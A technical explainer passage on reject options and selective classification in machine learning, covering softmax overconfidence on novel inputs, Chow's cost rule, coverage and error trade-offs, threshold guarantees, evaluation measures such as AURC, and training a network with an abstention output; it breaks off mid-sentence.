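# Reject categories in machine learning, and the risk of treating unintelligible inputs as noise

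## What a reject category is, and why a classifier without one has to guess

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, a digit reader takes an image of a handwritten mark and returns one of ten digits, and a diagnostic classifier takes a chest X-ray and returns one of several conditions. The listed classes are called known classes, and the model learns to distinguish them by training on labeled examples. A reject category is an additional output for inputs that the classifier assigns to none of the known classes. It is also called a reject option or abstention, and *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) lists several more names, including "selective classification" and "no-decision classification".

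The usual reason for having a reject category is that a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Denker, Gardner and colleagues built a digit reader for the US mail in the late 1980s. They explain in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* that when the machine cannot classify a digit, the Post Office may still find the destination by other means, which is expensive but much less so than sending the envelope to the wrong place. Handing a rejected input to a person or another system for a decision is called deferral.

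Rejection can also lead people to treat an input as noise because the system cannot interpret it. The input may still carry information, which is lost if they drop it from the training data or ignore it in use.

### From scores to a forced guess

A typical neural network classifier works in two steps. It converts the input into features, a list of numbers that summarizes it, and then computes from those features one score for each of the K known classes. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

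pᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ)

Here gᵢ is the score for class i, and the sum runs over all K known classes. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

Suppose a small classifier has categories only for the digits 0, 1 and 7, and someone gives it a picture of a shoe. The scores in this table are invented.

| Input | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 7 | Softmax probabilities (0, 1, 7) |
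|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a shoe | −9.0 | −9.8 | −7.0 | 11%, 5%, 84% |
| Untidy handwritten 7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 11%, 5%, 84% |

For the shoe, the three exponentials are about 0.00012, 0.00006 and 0.00091. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities that sum to one, and the answer is 7. The untidy 7 gets the same probabilities, because each of its scores is 10 higher than the shoe's and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The shoe was unusual in scoring badly on every class, and the division removes that information.

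Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, attribute the misreading of outliers to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one over the known classes, which leaves some known class with a high probability. But with ten digits, that requirement only forces the top probability to be at least 10%, and a classifier that gave the shoe 10% for every digit would at least look unsure. The high probability also depends on training, because a network that learns only to separate the known classes divides the whole feature space among them. An outlier is therefore likely to land inside some class's region, possibly far from any border. This kind of training rests on what Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the closed-set assumption, that inputs in use come from the same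 distribution as the training data.

Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, ran an experiment similar to the one with the shoe. The network was trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then given pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Uncertainty was measured by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. A randomly chosen garment had higher entropy than a randomly chosen digit about 97% of the time. But some garments still had very low entropy, meaning the network classified them as digits with high confidence, and some malformed digits had high entropy.

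### Ambiguity and novelty

A classifier can reject an input for two different reasons. Ambiguity rejection applies when two or more known classes fit about equally well. A mark whose top loop almost closes could be a 4 or a 9, and even a careful human might hesitate. Novelty rejection applies when the input is unlike anything in the training data. The Cyrillic letter Ж is a clear character, but no digit fits it.

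Most systems reject an input when its confidence score falls below a threshold. Denker and colleagues based their score on the gap between the network's two highest outputs. The gap is small for the mark between 4 and 9, so the reader correctly rejects it. The gap for Ж could be any size, because training never fixed what the scores for such a shape should be. If its strokes resemble the ones that separate an 8 from the other digits, the reader may return 8 with a wide margin.

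But the score only measures how strongly the model favors one known class over the others, assuming that one of them is right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution at all. In the paper's example, a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane shares the features that tell cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither.

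They also measured the confusion in both directions on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Some ordinary ImageNet photos show several objects, so more than one label would be correct. These photos gave high uncertainty, and confidence-based scores could hardly tell them from photos of unseen classes. Given one photo of each kind, the scores ranked the pair correctly with a probability of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In the other direction, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based methods also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. These results are consistent with the 97% for digits and clothing, because clothes are very different from digits and the multi-object photos are a deliberately hard subset. Low confidence often accompanies novelty, but not reliably.

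Two numbers describe how a reject category affects a model's results: coverage, the share of inputs the model answers, and selective error, the error rate among those answers. Denker and colleagues' digit classifier misread about 6% of roughly 10,000 digits from real envelopes when it answered every time. When it rejected 14%, coverage fell to 86% and selective error to 1%. Rejection cut the number of misread digits from roughly 600 to 86, but it also left about 1,400 digits unread, close to 900 of which the classifier would have read correctly.

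### "I cannot interpret this" and "this is noise"

Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is variation that carries no learnable information about the answer, such as sensor static or random labels. Valdenegro-Toro's example is measuring a table with a ruler, where the readings vary slightly and the hundredth is no more exact than the first. Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty is the kind that more data or a better model would remove. For example, a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat will do badly on cats, and training it on more cats would fix this.

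Either can leave a model unable to give a reliable answer, and the output alone does not show which is the cause. "I cannot interpret this" means that the model, with its training and features, has no dependable answer. "This is noise" is a much stronger claim about the input, because it implies that no other model could learn anything about the answer from it either. The first statement does not imply the second. For example, a model trained to read only digits cannot interpret the letter Ж, but a Russian schoolchild can read it easily.

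*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of bits. Without the seed, no feasible test can do more than negligibly better than chance at telling a strong generator's output from coin flips. Someone who has the seed can predict every bit, so the same string is random for one observer and fully ordered for another. An observer who will never get the seed loses nothing in practice by treating the string as noise, but would be wrong to conclude that nobody could read it.

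Apparent noise in ordinary data can be reduced in several ways. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a model that tracks more hidden variables can find structure in what a simpler model treats as irreducible noise. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends measuring more about each input when extra samples don't reduce the uncertainty. For example, the mark between 4 and 9 may be impossible to classify from a still image, but Denker and colleagues remarked that digits entered with a mouse would have been much easier to classify, partly because the order of the strokes is then available.

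Researchers disagree about which uncertainty counts as irreducible. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that includes any error the chosen type of model cannot eliminate, and another that includes only uncertainty in the data. Under the first definition, fitting a straight line to a curved boundary creates "irreducible" uncertainty that a curved model would remove. People who then read "irreducible" as "noise" mistakenly attribute to the input an error caused by the choice of model.

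Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual test for noise, collecting more data and watching whether the uncertainty shrinks, can fail completely. In Young's construction, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, a hidden bit determines the label, and nothing in the first region depends on that bit. However much data a model gets from the first region, it still has one full bit of uncertainty about a label in the second. A single labeled example from the second region removes all of that uncertainty, so it was never noise, even though the test would have classified it as noise indefinitely.

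The total separation of the two regions is artificial, but Young shows that the difficulty decreases only gradually as they begin to mix. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the share that comes from the second region. If that share is one in 10,000, a data set of 1,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing none from that region.

Engineers can still have good reason to discard some of the variation in their inputs. Denker and colleagues deliberately removed what they called "meaningless variations", mainly the slant of the writing and the width of the pen stroke. Their classifiers made at least five times as many errors on the raw images as on the processed ones, although the processing also extracted useful features, so removing the variations accounts for only part of the improvement. The removal was justified because the engineers knew, before any classifier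 had failed on a thick 7, that the width of the stroke doesn't change which digit it is. (Pen width might well be evidence for someone trying to identify the writer.) Failing to interpret an input doesn't give engineers this kind of knowledge about what is irrelevant.

### Where the rejection can sit

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) sorts designs by how the part that rejects relates to the part that classifies.

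A separate filter learns what the training data look like, for instance by fitting a boundary around them, and passes only the inputs that fall inside to the classifier. It works with any classifier, including one already in use, and saves computation when the classifier needs a lot of it. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) proposes a pipeline of this kind for cases such as a non-medical picture that a medical model would otherwise give the single label "tuberculosis". A filter suits novelty rejection, but it has no access to the classifier's behavior and will normally let through the mark between 4 and 9, which looks much like the training data.

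A threshold on the classifier's output has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. After the classifier runs, the system rejects the input if the confidence score is at or below the threshold, which Chow's rule sets according to how bad an error is compared with a rejection. The score may be the top softmax probability or the amount of disagreement among several models. Developers can add a threshold to a finished model, and the scores need not be accurate probabilities as long as they rank inputs in the right order. But the method depends on a good score. In their survey, Hendrickx and colleagues note that most classifiers learn how labels depend on inputs but not how common those inputs are, so a threshold handles ambiguity better than novelty. They trace ambiguity both to classes that really overlap and to models too simple for the true boundary, and a rejection doesn't show which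 is responsible.

The last possibility is to make rejection a part of the trained model, with its own output. Training can then adjust classification and rejection to each other, at the price of a more specialized design and, often, a new learning algorithm. Cheng and colleagues' method is a compact example. They add 1 to the denominator of the softmax formula, which works like an extra class whose score is always zero:

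pᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(gⱼ))

The remaining probability goes to "none of these". With the invented scores from the table, the shoe now gets 99.9% for "none of these", while the untidy 7 keeps 80% for 7 and gets only 4% for rejection. The result again depends on how high the scores are. This helps only if the height of a score is meaningful, so Cheng and colleagues train the network on a yes-or-no question for each class ("is this a 7 or not?"). This training needs no examples of outliers, but it doesn't guarantee that every real shoe will score low on all the questions.

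Designers can also combine a filter with a threshold and reject any input that either one rejects. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that when both would reject an input, this rule does not show why. The reason matters because a second look may be enough to identify an ambiguous digit, while recognizing a run of Cyrillic letters requires new classes and new training data.

### From character readers to language models

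In 1957 C. K. Chow described a character recognizer with one channel for each character and a separate "rejection channel". VisionBib's bibliography *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues* credits that paper with introducing rejection into classification. Mail sorting kept the idea in use. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported 1% error on zip-code digits with about 9% rejected, and for *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (1993), Bromley and Denker trained a reader on images that were not digits. When the US standards agency NIST scored more than 40 character readers for the First Census OCR Systems Conference, most of the results came with confidence files, and most of the others came with files marking the rejected characters. The problem returned with deep networks.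 Li and colleagues date the modern work on out-of-distribution inputs, those drawn from a different source than the training data, to about 2016, when Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the top softmax probability as a baseline for detecting them. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) links the renewed interest to the use of machine learning where mistakes have serious consequences. Language models choose each piece of text through a softmax over a fixed vocabulary, so "I don't know" is one more string that the model may or may not produce. Valdenegro-Toro observes that most of these models are not properly trained to estimate their own uncertainty.

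## When rejecting beats guessing, and what it costs in coverage

Rejecting an input is better than guessing when a guess would do more harm, on average, than no answer. The harm a rejection does depends on what happens next. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of ordering more medical tests and of passing a caller from an automated phone system to a customer representative. C. K. Chow turned this comparison into a rule, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) presents the rule along with a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

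### Chow's rule

Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1 and a rejection cost d. Assume for now that the classifier knows the true probability of each class for a given input, and call the highest of these probabilities m. If the classifier answers, its best choice is the class with probability m, and it will be wrong with probability 1 − m. The expected cost of answering is then

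m × 0 + (1 − m) × 1 = 1 − m

Rejecting costs d whatever the true class is. The rule is therefore to reject when

1 − m > d

and otherwise to answer with the most probable class. It makes the cheaper choice for each input separately, so no other rule has a lower expected total cost. With d = 0.1, the classifier answers only when it is at least 90% sure.

Correct answers can have a cost too. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the ratio that then takes the place of d:

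(cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

Suppose sorting an envelope by machine costs 1 cent, sorting it by hand costs 6 cents and sending it to the wrong city costs 51 cents. Compared with sorting it correctly by machine, hand sorting costs 5 cents more and an error costs 50 cents more, so d is again 5/50, or 0.1.

If d is too high, rejecting never beats guessing. The probabilities of K classes add up to one, so the highest is at least 1/K, and guessing that class has at most a 1 − 1/K chance of error. The rule therefore answers every time when d is at least 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten digits. This argument assumes that one of the known classes is correct. If the input is a picture of a shoe, any digit is certain to be wrong, so rejecting it would be better at any d below 1.

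Applying the rule only requires determining whether the top probability is above the threshold, not estimating its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when d is 0.2, top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. Some methods that train rejection into the model make use of this.

Chow's relation describes how errors fall as rejections rise. Let t = 1 − d be the lowest top probability at which the classifier still answers. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, write both rates in terms of f(w), the density of inputs whose top probability is w:

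R(t) = ∫ f(w) dw, over all w below t

E(t) = ∫ (1 − w) f(w) dw, over all w from t to 1

R is the share of inputs that the classifier rejects, and E is the share of all inputs that it answers wrongly. (Selective error is E divided by the coverage, 1 − R.) If t rises slightly, the inputs with a top probability of almost exactly t move from answered to rejected, and a fraction 1 − t of them would have been errors. So

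dE/dR = −(1 − t) = −d

At a threshold of 0.9, rejecting another hundred inputs removes about 10 errors and 90 correct answers. At 0.99, it removes one error and 99 correct answers, so removing the last few errors requires a large loss of coverage.

The same relation lets someone calculate the error rate without labels, by counting the inputs the classifier rejects at each threshold and adding up the errors each step removes. It also limits how much the rule can reject. Every rejected input has a chance of error above d, so, as Hellman and Raviv show for two classes, the rejection rate can't exceed the error rate without rejection, divided by d. A classifier that is wrong 6% of the time never rejects more than 60% of its inputs at d = 0.1. Both results depend on the probabilities being exact.

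### A worked example

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs. Its top probability is 0.99 for 800 of them, 0.80 for 150 and 0.55 for 50. If the classifier has to answer every time, the expected number of errors is 800 × 0.01 + 150 × 0.20 + 50 × 0.45 = 8 + 30 + 22.5 = 60.5.

| Setting | Rejected | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | 0 | 100% | 60.5 | 6.05% | 60.5 |
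| Rejection costs 0.1 | 200 | 80% | 8 | 1% | 8 + 20 = 28 |
| Rejection costs 0.3 | 50 | 95% | 38 | 4% | 38 + 15 = 53 |

At d = 0.1, the rule rejects both the 0.80 group and the 0.55 group because their chances of error, 0.20 and 0.45, are greater than d. This more than halves the expected loss. On average, the classifier would have answered 52.5 of the 200 rejected inputs incorrectly and the other 147.5 correctly. At d = 0.3, the 0.80 group's chance of error is below d, so the rule rejects only the 50 hardest inputs and reduces the loss much less.

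A badly placed threshold can be worse than having no reject category. If someone kept rejecting all 200 inputs when each rejection carried a penalty of 0.3, the total penalty would be 8 + 60 = 68, which is more than the 60.5 for guessing every time.

If we add 100 inputs that belong to no known class but get a top probability of 0.99, the rule accepts all of them at d = 0.1. A digit classifier sometimes gives pictures of clothing scores this high. The rule now answers 900 inputs and gets 108 wrong, so selective error rises from 1% to 12% and the total cost from 28 to 128. We can't detect this increase from the classifier's probabilities, which still imply 1% error.

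Moving the threshold would not help either. The 100 new inputs have the same score as the 800 good ones, so any threshold accepts both groups or rejects both. Correcting the score would not separate them. Of the 900 inputs that score 0.99, 88% get a correct answer, so their corrected score would be 0.88, and at d = 0.1 the rule would then reject every input it received. Rejecting all 1,100 would lower the total loss to 110 but reduce coverage to zero.

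### Fixing the coverage or the error rate instead

People often can't give a value for d. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that can hand control back to the driver, where it is hard to set sensible costs for disengaging and for making a mistake. A fixed cost also doesn't limit the number of rejections, as *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning* (2015) observes. That is a problem when people can process only so many rejected inputs in a given time, the case that *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) addresses. If the clerks in a mail center can read 200 envelopes an hour by hand, a rule that sends them 600 an hour has failed, even if each rejection had a lower expected cost than guessing.

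Two common alternatives are to minimize selective error at a required coverage and to maximize coverage within a set limit on selective error.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, prove that these two problems and the fixed-cost problem all have an optimal solution of the same form. The classifier finds the answer with the lowest expected cost, which is 1 − m when every error costs 1. It gives that answer if the expected cost is below a threshold α, rejects if it is above α, and answers with some fixed probability if it is exactly α.

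For any given coverage, the best system rejects the inputs it is most likely to get wrong. If a system answers an input with a 20% chance of error and rejects one with a 5% chance, swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors without changing coverage. The designer must still choose how many inputs to reject.

In the worked example, answering only the 0.99 group gives a selective error of 1%, and adding the whole 0.80 group raises it to 4%. If the maximum is 2%, the system can add about 44 of the 150 inputs in the 0.80 group, so it answers each of them with a probability of about 0.30, and coverage is 84%. If the requirement is instead 90% coverage, it answers each of the 150 with a probability of two thirds, and selective error is 3.1%. The system chooses at random because these inputs all have the same score, which rarely happens in practice.

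The 2% limit applies to the average error rate across all answers, so individual answers can be riskier. Each answer for an input in the 0.80 group has a 20% chance of being wrong, but safer answers bring the average down. A fixed threshold on 1 − m, as in the fixed-cost version, limits the risk of each individual answer.

The three versions also behave differently when the inputs change. With a fixed cost, α stays equal to d, so a batch of untidy handwriting leads to more rejections. With a required coverage, α has to rise, so the classifier makes more errors instead. A threshold chosen on a limited sample will also miss the required coverage slightly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) puts the typical deviation on the order of √(c(1 − c)/n) for coverage c and n examples, which is about 1.3 percentage points for 80% coverage and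 1,000 examples.

Franc and colleagues' result applies only when the goal can be written as a single cost averaged over inputs, which isn't true of every goal. *Learning to reject meets longtail learning* shows that thresholding the top probability is no longer optimal when each class's error rate counts equally, however rare the class.

Counting every error equally can also overstate the benefit of rejection. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) weights errors on online comments in a toxicity data set by how strongly each comment's labelers agreed. A mistake on a comment where ten labelers agreed unanimously counts about seven times as much as one where they split six to four. A simple text classifier had an error rate of 5.3%, but its errors made up only 1.8% of the total possible weight, because most were on comments that people also disagreed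 about. A fine-tuned neural network reduced the error rate to 4.7% but left the weighted figure at 1.8%. The two figures were much closer for plant photographs (11.7% and 10.4%), so the size of the gap depends on the task. Where the gap is large, a reject category that mainly removes ambiguous inputs is preventing the errors with the least weight.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Real classifiers only have estimates of the class probabilities. If every estimate is too high in the same way, so that the inputs stay in the right order, moving the threshold fixes the problem. Estimates that are too high for some inputs and too low for others are harder to fix.

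Suppose that d is 0.1 and a digit reader has two groups of doubtful inputs. It labels the first group 7 with a probability of 0.93, but only 85% of them are sevens. It labels the second group 1 with a probability of 0.87, and 95% of them are ones. The right decision is to reject the first group and answer the second, but no single probability threshold does this. A threshold of 0.90 does the opposite, 0.86 accepts both groups, and 0.95 rejects both.

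Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, where the estimates are accurate far from the overlap but wrong inside it. Chow's rule then accepts some inputs it should reject on one side and rejects some it should accept on the other. They propose a separate threshold for each predicted class. In the example above, thresholds of 0.95 for sevens and 0.85 for ones give the correct decision in both cases.

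Fumera and colleagues report a proof that, for any rejection rate, some set of separate class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold. This is a weak guarantee, because setting all the thresholds to the same value gives Chow's rule. The evidence that separate thresholds help comes from an experiment on optical and radar remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England, in which two classifiers assigned pixels to five kinds of field, such as carrots or bare soil. Class thresholds gave higher accuracy than the single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%. But they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy, and five thresholds can fit the chance features of a sample more closely than one can, so the advantage may well be smaller on new pixels.

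Class thresholds can only correct confidence errors that depend on the predicted class. If the classifier is overconfident about some inputs it labels as sevens and underconfident about others, it ranks inputs within that class in the wrong order and needs a better confidence score.

### The accuracy-coverage curve and its upper limit

An accuracy-coverage curve shows how well a confidence score orders the inputs. The evaluator accepts inputs one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records the accuracy among those accepted so far. The curve ends at 100% coverage, where accuracy equals that of the classifier without rejection, called *a* here.

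The best possible ordering ranks every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. Accuracy then stays at 1 until coverage reaches a, the fraction of all answers that are correct. Every answer added after that is wrong, so accuracy at coverage c falls to a/c. Rabanser and Papernot call this curve the perfect-ordering bound, and they call the distance between it and the real curve the selective classification gap.

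In the worked example, a is 0.9395. At 80% coverage, the bound is 100% and the rule achieves 99%. At 95% coverage, the bound is 0.9395/0.95, or 98.9%, and the rule achieves 96%. The classifier fell short even though it had exact probabilities and used the best possible rule. Reaching the bound would require identifying which 8 of the 800 inputs in the 0.99 group it would misclassify, and the inputs do not contain that information.

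*OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) compared real systems with the same bound, using results that more than 25 organizations had submitted for the Census conference's test of 58,646 digits. Geist and Wilkinson scored how efficiently each system began rejecting errors, from 0 for random rejection to 1 for perfect rejection. All but three of the systems they fitted scored between 0.53 and 0.74, a surprisingly narrow range given that the systems used very different methods and the highest error rate was more than five times the lowest. Rejection also became less efficient as it continued, because fewer errors remained and the next rejected answer was less likely to be wrong.

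Geist also read the first 10,000 digits by eye. After rejecting 1.2% as ambiguous, Geist had an error rate of 0.35%, less than a quarter of the best machine's at the same rejection rate. Geist was only one reader, but the result suggests that much of the machines' difficulty came from their own limitations rather than from illegible handwriting.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources and prove that it is at most the sum of one term per source.

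- Noise covers inputs whose label remains uncertain even for the best possible classifier with the same features. Among photographs that people had relabeled, those with the most disagreement had the lowest accuracy-coverage curves.
- Model limits are errors that a more flexible model would avoid. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on a set of car pictures, larger networks came closer to the bound than a small one.
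- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It equals the model's accuracy on the best possible selection minus its accuracy on the one that the score actually makes.
- Sampling error comes from measuring the curve on a finite test set, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- The last term covers imperfect training and shift, a difference between the inputs in training and in use. When Rabanser and Papernot blurred or otherwise corrupted test images, the curve fell further below its bound as the corruption got worse. It also fell when they tested a cancer detector on data from a different hospital system.

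The split helps in deciding what to try next, since a larger network won't help with bad labels and better labels won't help with a poor score. But the terms only add up to an upper limit, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, so a larger network often improves the ranking too.

### Why recalibration barely changes the ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers with a score of 0.80 are correct. Engineers often recalibrate a trained model by correcting its scores with a function fit on labeled examples. Whether this helps with rejection depends on how they set the threshold.

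Suppose the classifier in the worked example is overconfident and gives scores of 0.999, 0.97 and 0.93 to the groups that should get 0.99, 0.80 and 0.55. At d = 0.1, Chow's rule then accepts everything, and the cost is 60.5 instead of 28. Recalibrating the classifier corrects the scores and therefore the decisions. Calibration matters a great deal when the cost of rejection is fixed.

Correcting overconfident scores does not change the accuracy-coverage curve if the correcting function always gives a higher output for a higher score. The inputs stay in the same order of confidence, so someone who sets the threshold to accept the most confident 80% accepts the same inputs with or without the correction.

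Temperature scaling, the most widely used method of recalibration, is a partial exception. It divides all the class scores by a constant T before the softmax. With three or more classes, this can change which of two inputs has the higher top probability. Rabanser and Papernot give this example:

| Class scores | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
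| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

For the first input, two classes score moderately below the top class, while for the second, one class scores very close to the top and another far below it. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities, which lowers the top class's probability more for the first input because both of the other classes can gain. Such swaps require a fairly precise match between the two sets of scores, so Rabanser and Papernot expect few of them. In their tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Earlier studies that they cite reached conflicting results on whether recalibration helps or harms rejection. Some of the conflict comes from the choice of recalibration method. Histogram binning, for example, gives many inputs the same score, so the choice between them becomes random.

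Reducing the gap requires a score that uses new information about each input. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, partly because the networks tend to disagree on the inputs they get wrong. To test whether a score has room to improve, they also train a small second network to predict, from the classifier's internal features, when the classifier will be wrong. If this network predicts the mistakes better than the classifier's confidence does, the features contain information that the score leaves out. The second network improved only a little on ordinary softmax confidence for the easy ten-class CIFAR-10 images, and much more for CIFAR-100 and the car pictures.

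### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A developer who wants at most 1% selective error could try several thresholds on labeled examples and keep the loosest one that meets the target. But the observed error rate might be low by luck, and trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method accounts for both problems. It takes a trained classifier, any confidence score, a target error rate and a small allowed probability of failure δ.

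1. Take m labeled examples that the classifier was not trained on, and sort them by confidence score.
2. Try the score of the middle example as the threshold. Count the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Calculate an upper limit b for the true error rate, as explained below.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise raise it. Halve the remaining range and repeat, about log₂ m times in all.

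The upper limit b is the solution of

Σⱼ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉, with j running from 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate is b. A true rate above b would make so few errors very unlikely. Dividing δ by the number of thresholds tried keeps the chance of being misled by any of them below δ.

The formula shows how much data a guarantee needs. With 5,000 examples, the method tries 13 thresholds. For δ = 0.001 and a target error rate of 1%, it needs 943 accepted examples even if the classifier gets every one right. It can't guarantee an error rate of 0.1% with this much data, because even 5,000 correct answers would only prove a rate below about 0.19%.

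Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on standard image collections, with δ = 0.001 and the top softmax probability as the score. This is the coverage they measured on separate test images:

| Images | Coverage at 2% target error | Coverage at 5% target error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 21.3% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes, ResNet-50 network) | 25.9% | 48.8% |

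These networks date from 2017, and more accurate ones would answer more. The results still show how much coverage depends on the difficulty of the task, since meeting the same 2% target meant withholding 15% of the answers on an easy task and almost 80% on a hard one.

The guarantee behind these figures seems weaker than the stated 99.9%. For a 1% target on CIFAR-10, the network accepted 78.2% of about 5,000 examples with an error rate of 0.79%, or roughly 31 errors in 3,900 answers. Putting those counts into the formula gives an upper limit of about 1.5%, but Geifman and El-Yaniv report 0.99%. The error on the test images was 0.92%, below the target, so the threshold worked, but with a smaller safety margin than the method is supposed to provide.

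The proof assumes that the labeled examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs in use. The guarantee holds even if the score is bad, but coverage will be lower. In the worked example, the 100 inputs of no known class violate the assumption that the distributions match. If a developer sets the threshold on examples like the original 1,000, the guarantee can hold for inputs like those even though selective error in use is 12%. The guarantee also covers only the average over all accepted inputs, so errors can be much more common in some groups than in others.

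*Classification with Reject Option* uses conformal prediction to guarantee error rates. A conformal predictor returns a set of plausible labels whose size depends on a chosen significance level, and the system answers only when the set contains exactly one label. At a strict level many sets contain several labels, and at a loose level many are empty, so two different levels can produce the same number of answers with different error rates. A developer therefore has to look at the whole curve of errors against rejections before choosing a level. On some data, a very low error rate requires an unacceptably high rejection rate.

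### Why summary measures disagree

Researchers who compare many models usually want one number for each instead of a curve. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) found no standard measure, and noted that the curve can be impractical to obtain for models that must be retrained for each rejection rate. Several measures are now in use, and they can rank the same models differently.

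AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective error over all coverage levels. Franc and colleagues describe it as the error to expect if someone picked the required coverage at random. AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues introduced in 2024, multiplies the selective error by coverage before averaging. It therefore averages the share of all inputs that get a wrong answer, which is E in Chow's relation. Rabanser and Papernot explain that this is meant to reduce the influence of very low coverage.

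Suppose two models each answer ten inputs and get two wrong. Model A is wrong on its most and least confident answers, and model B is wrong on its fourth and fifth most confident.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors | 1 and 10 | 4 and 5 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.194 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Model B scores better on AURC, and model A scores better on AUGRC. A's most confident answer is wrong, so its selective error is 100% when it answers one input and 50% when it answers two, and these values dominate the average used for AURC. AUGRC counts the same mistake as one wrong answer in ten inputs at every coverage level. Which model is better depends on how it will be used. If the system answers only the three inputs it is most confident about, B makes no errors and A makes one. If it answers seven, A makes one error and B makes two.

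A model can also get a good AURC by being accurate without any rejection, even if its confidence scores are poor. E-AURC corrects for this by subtracting the area that a perfect order would leave, so it measures the gap between the two over all coverage levels. But E-AURC can improve when a system gets more of its rejected answers wrong, a problem Geist and Wilkinson had already seen in the Census results. One system's rejection looked almost perfect, and far more efficient than the others', because the organization behind it had deliberately submitted an illegal character, which was certain to count as an error, for 90% of the answers it rejected. This lowered the system's accuracy without rejection and did nothing for the answers it kept. A developer who knows roughly what coverage the system will need can avoid most of these problems by comparing the models' selective error at that coverage.

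## How learning to reject changes training

A threshold on a finished classifier changes which inputs it answers, but not what it has learned. A network can also learn to reject while it learns the known classes. The difficulty is that an ordinary training set has no examples labeled "reject". Every image comes with one of the known classes, so the signal has to come from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The usual approach is a loss that makes rejecting a training example cheaper than getting it badly wrong but more expensive than getting it right. (Developers can also add outside examples to show the network what to reject, but the methods here do without them.)

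### The deep abstaining classifier

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, gave a network for K classes one extra output for rejection. The softmax runs over all K+1 outputs, so the probability of rejection, r, and the class probabilities add up to one. If p is the probability of the labeled class, the loss for one training example is

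(1 − r) × [−ln(p / (1 − r))] + α × ln(1 / (1 − r))

The expression in square brackets is the cross-entropy, the standard training loss, calculated as if there were no reject output. It is large when the labeled class gets a small share of the remaining probability. Multiplying it by 1 − r makes the error count for less as rejection becomes more likely. The second part penalizes rejection. It is zero at r = 0 and grows without limit as r approaches 1, with α setting how steeply it rises.

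Training adjusts the network in whatever direction lowers the loss. For a single example, that means raising the reject score when

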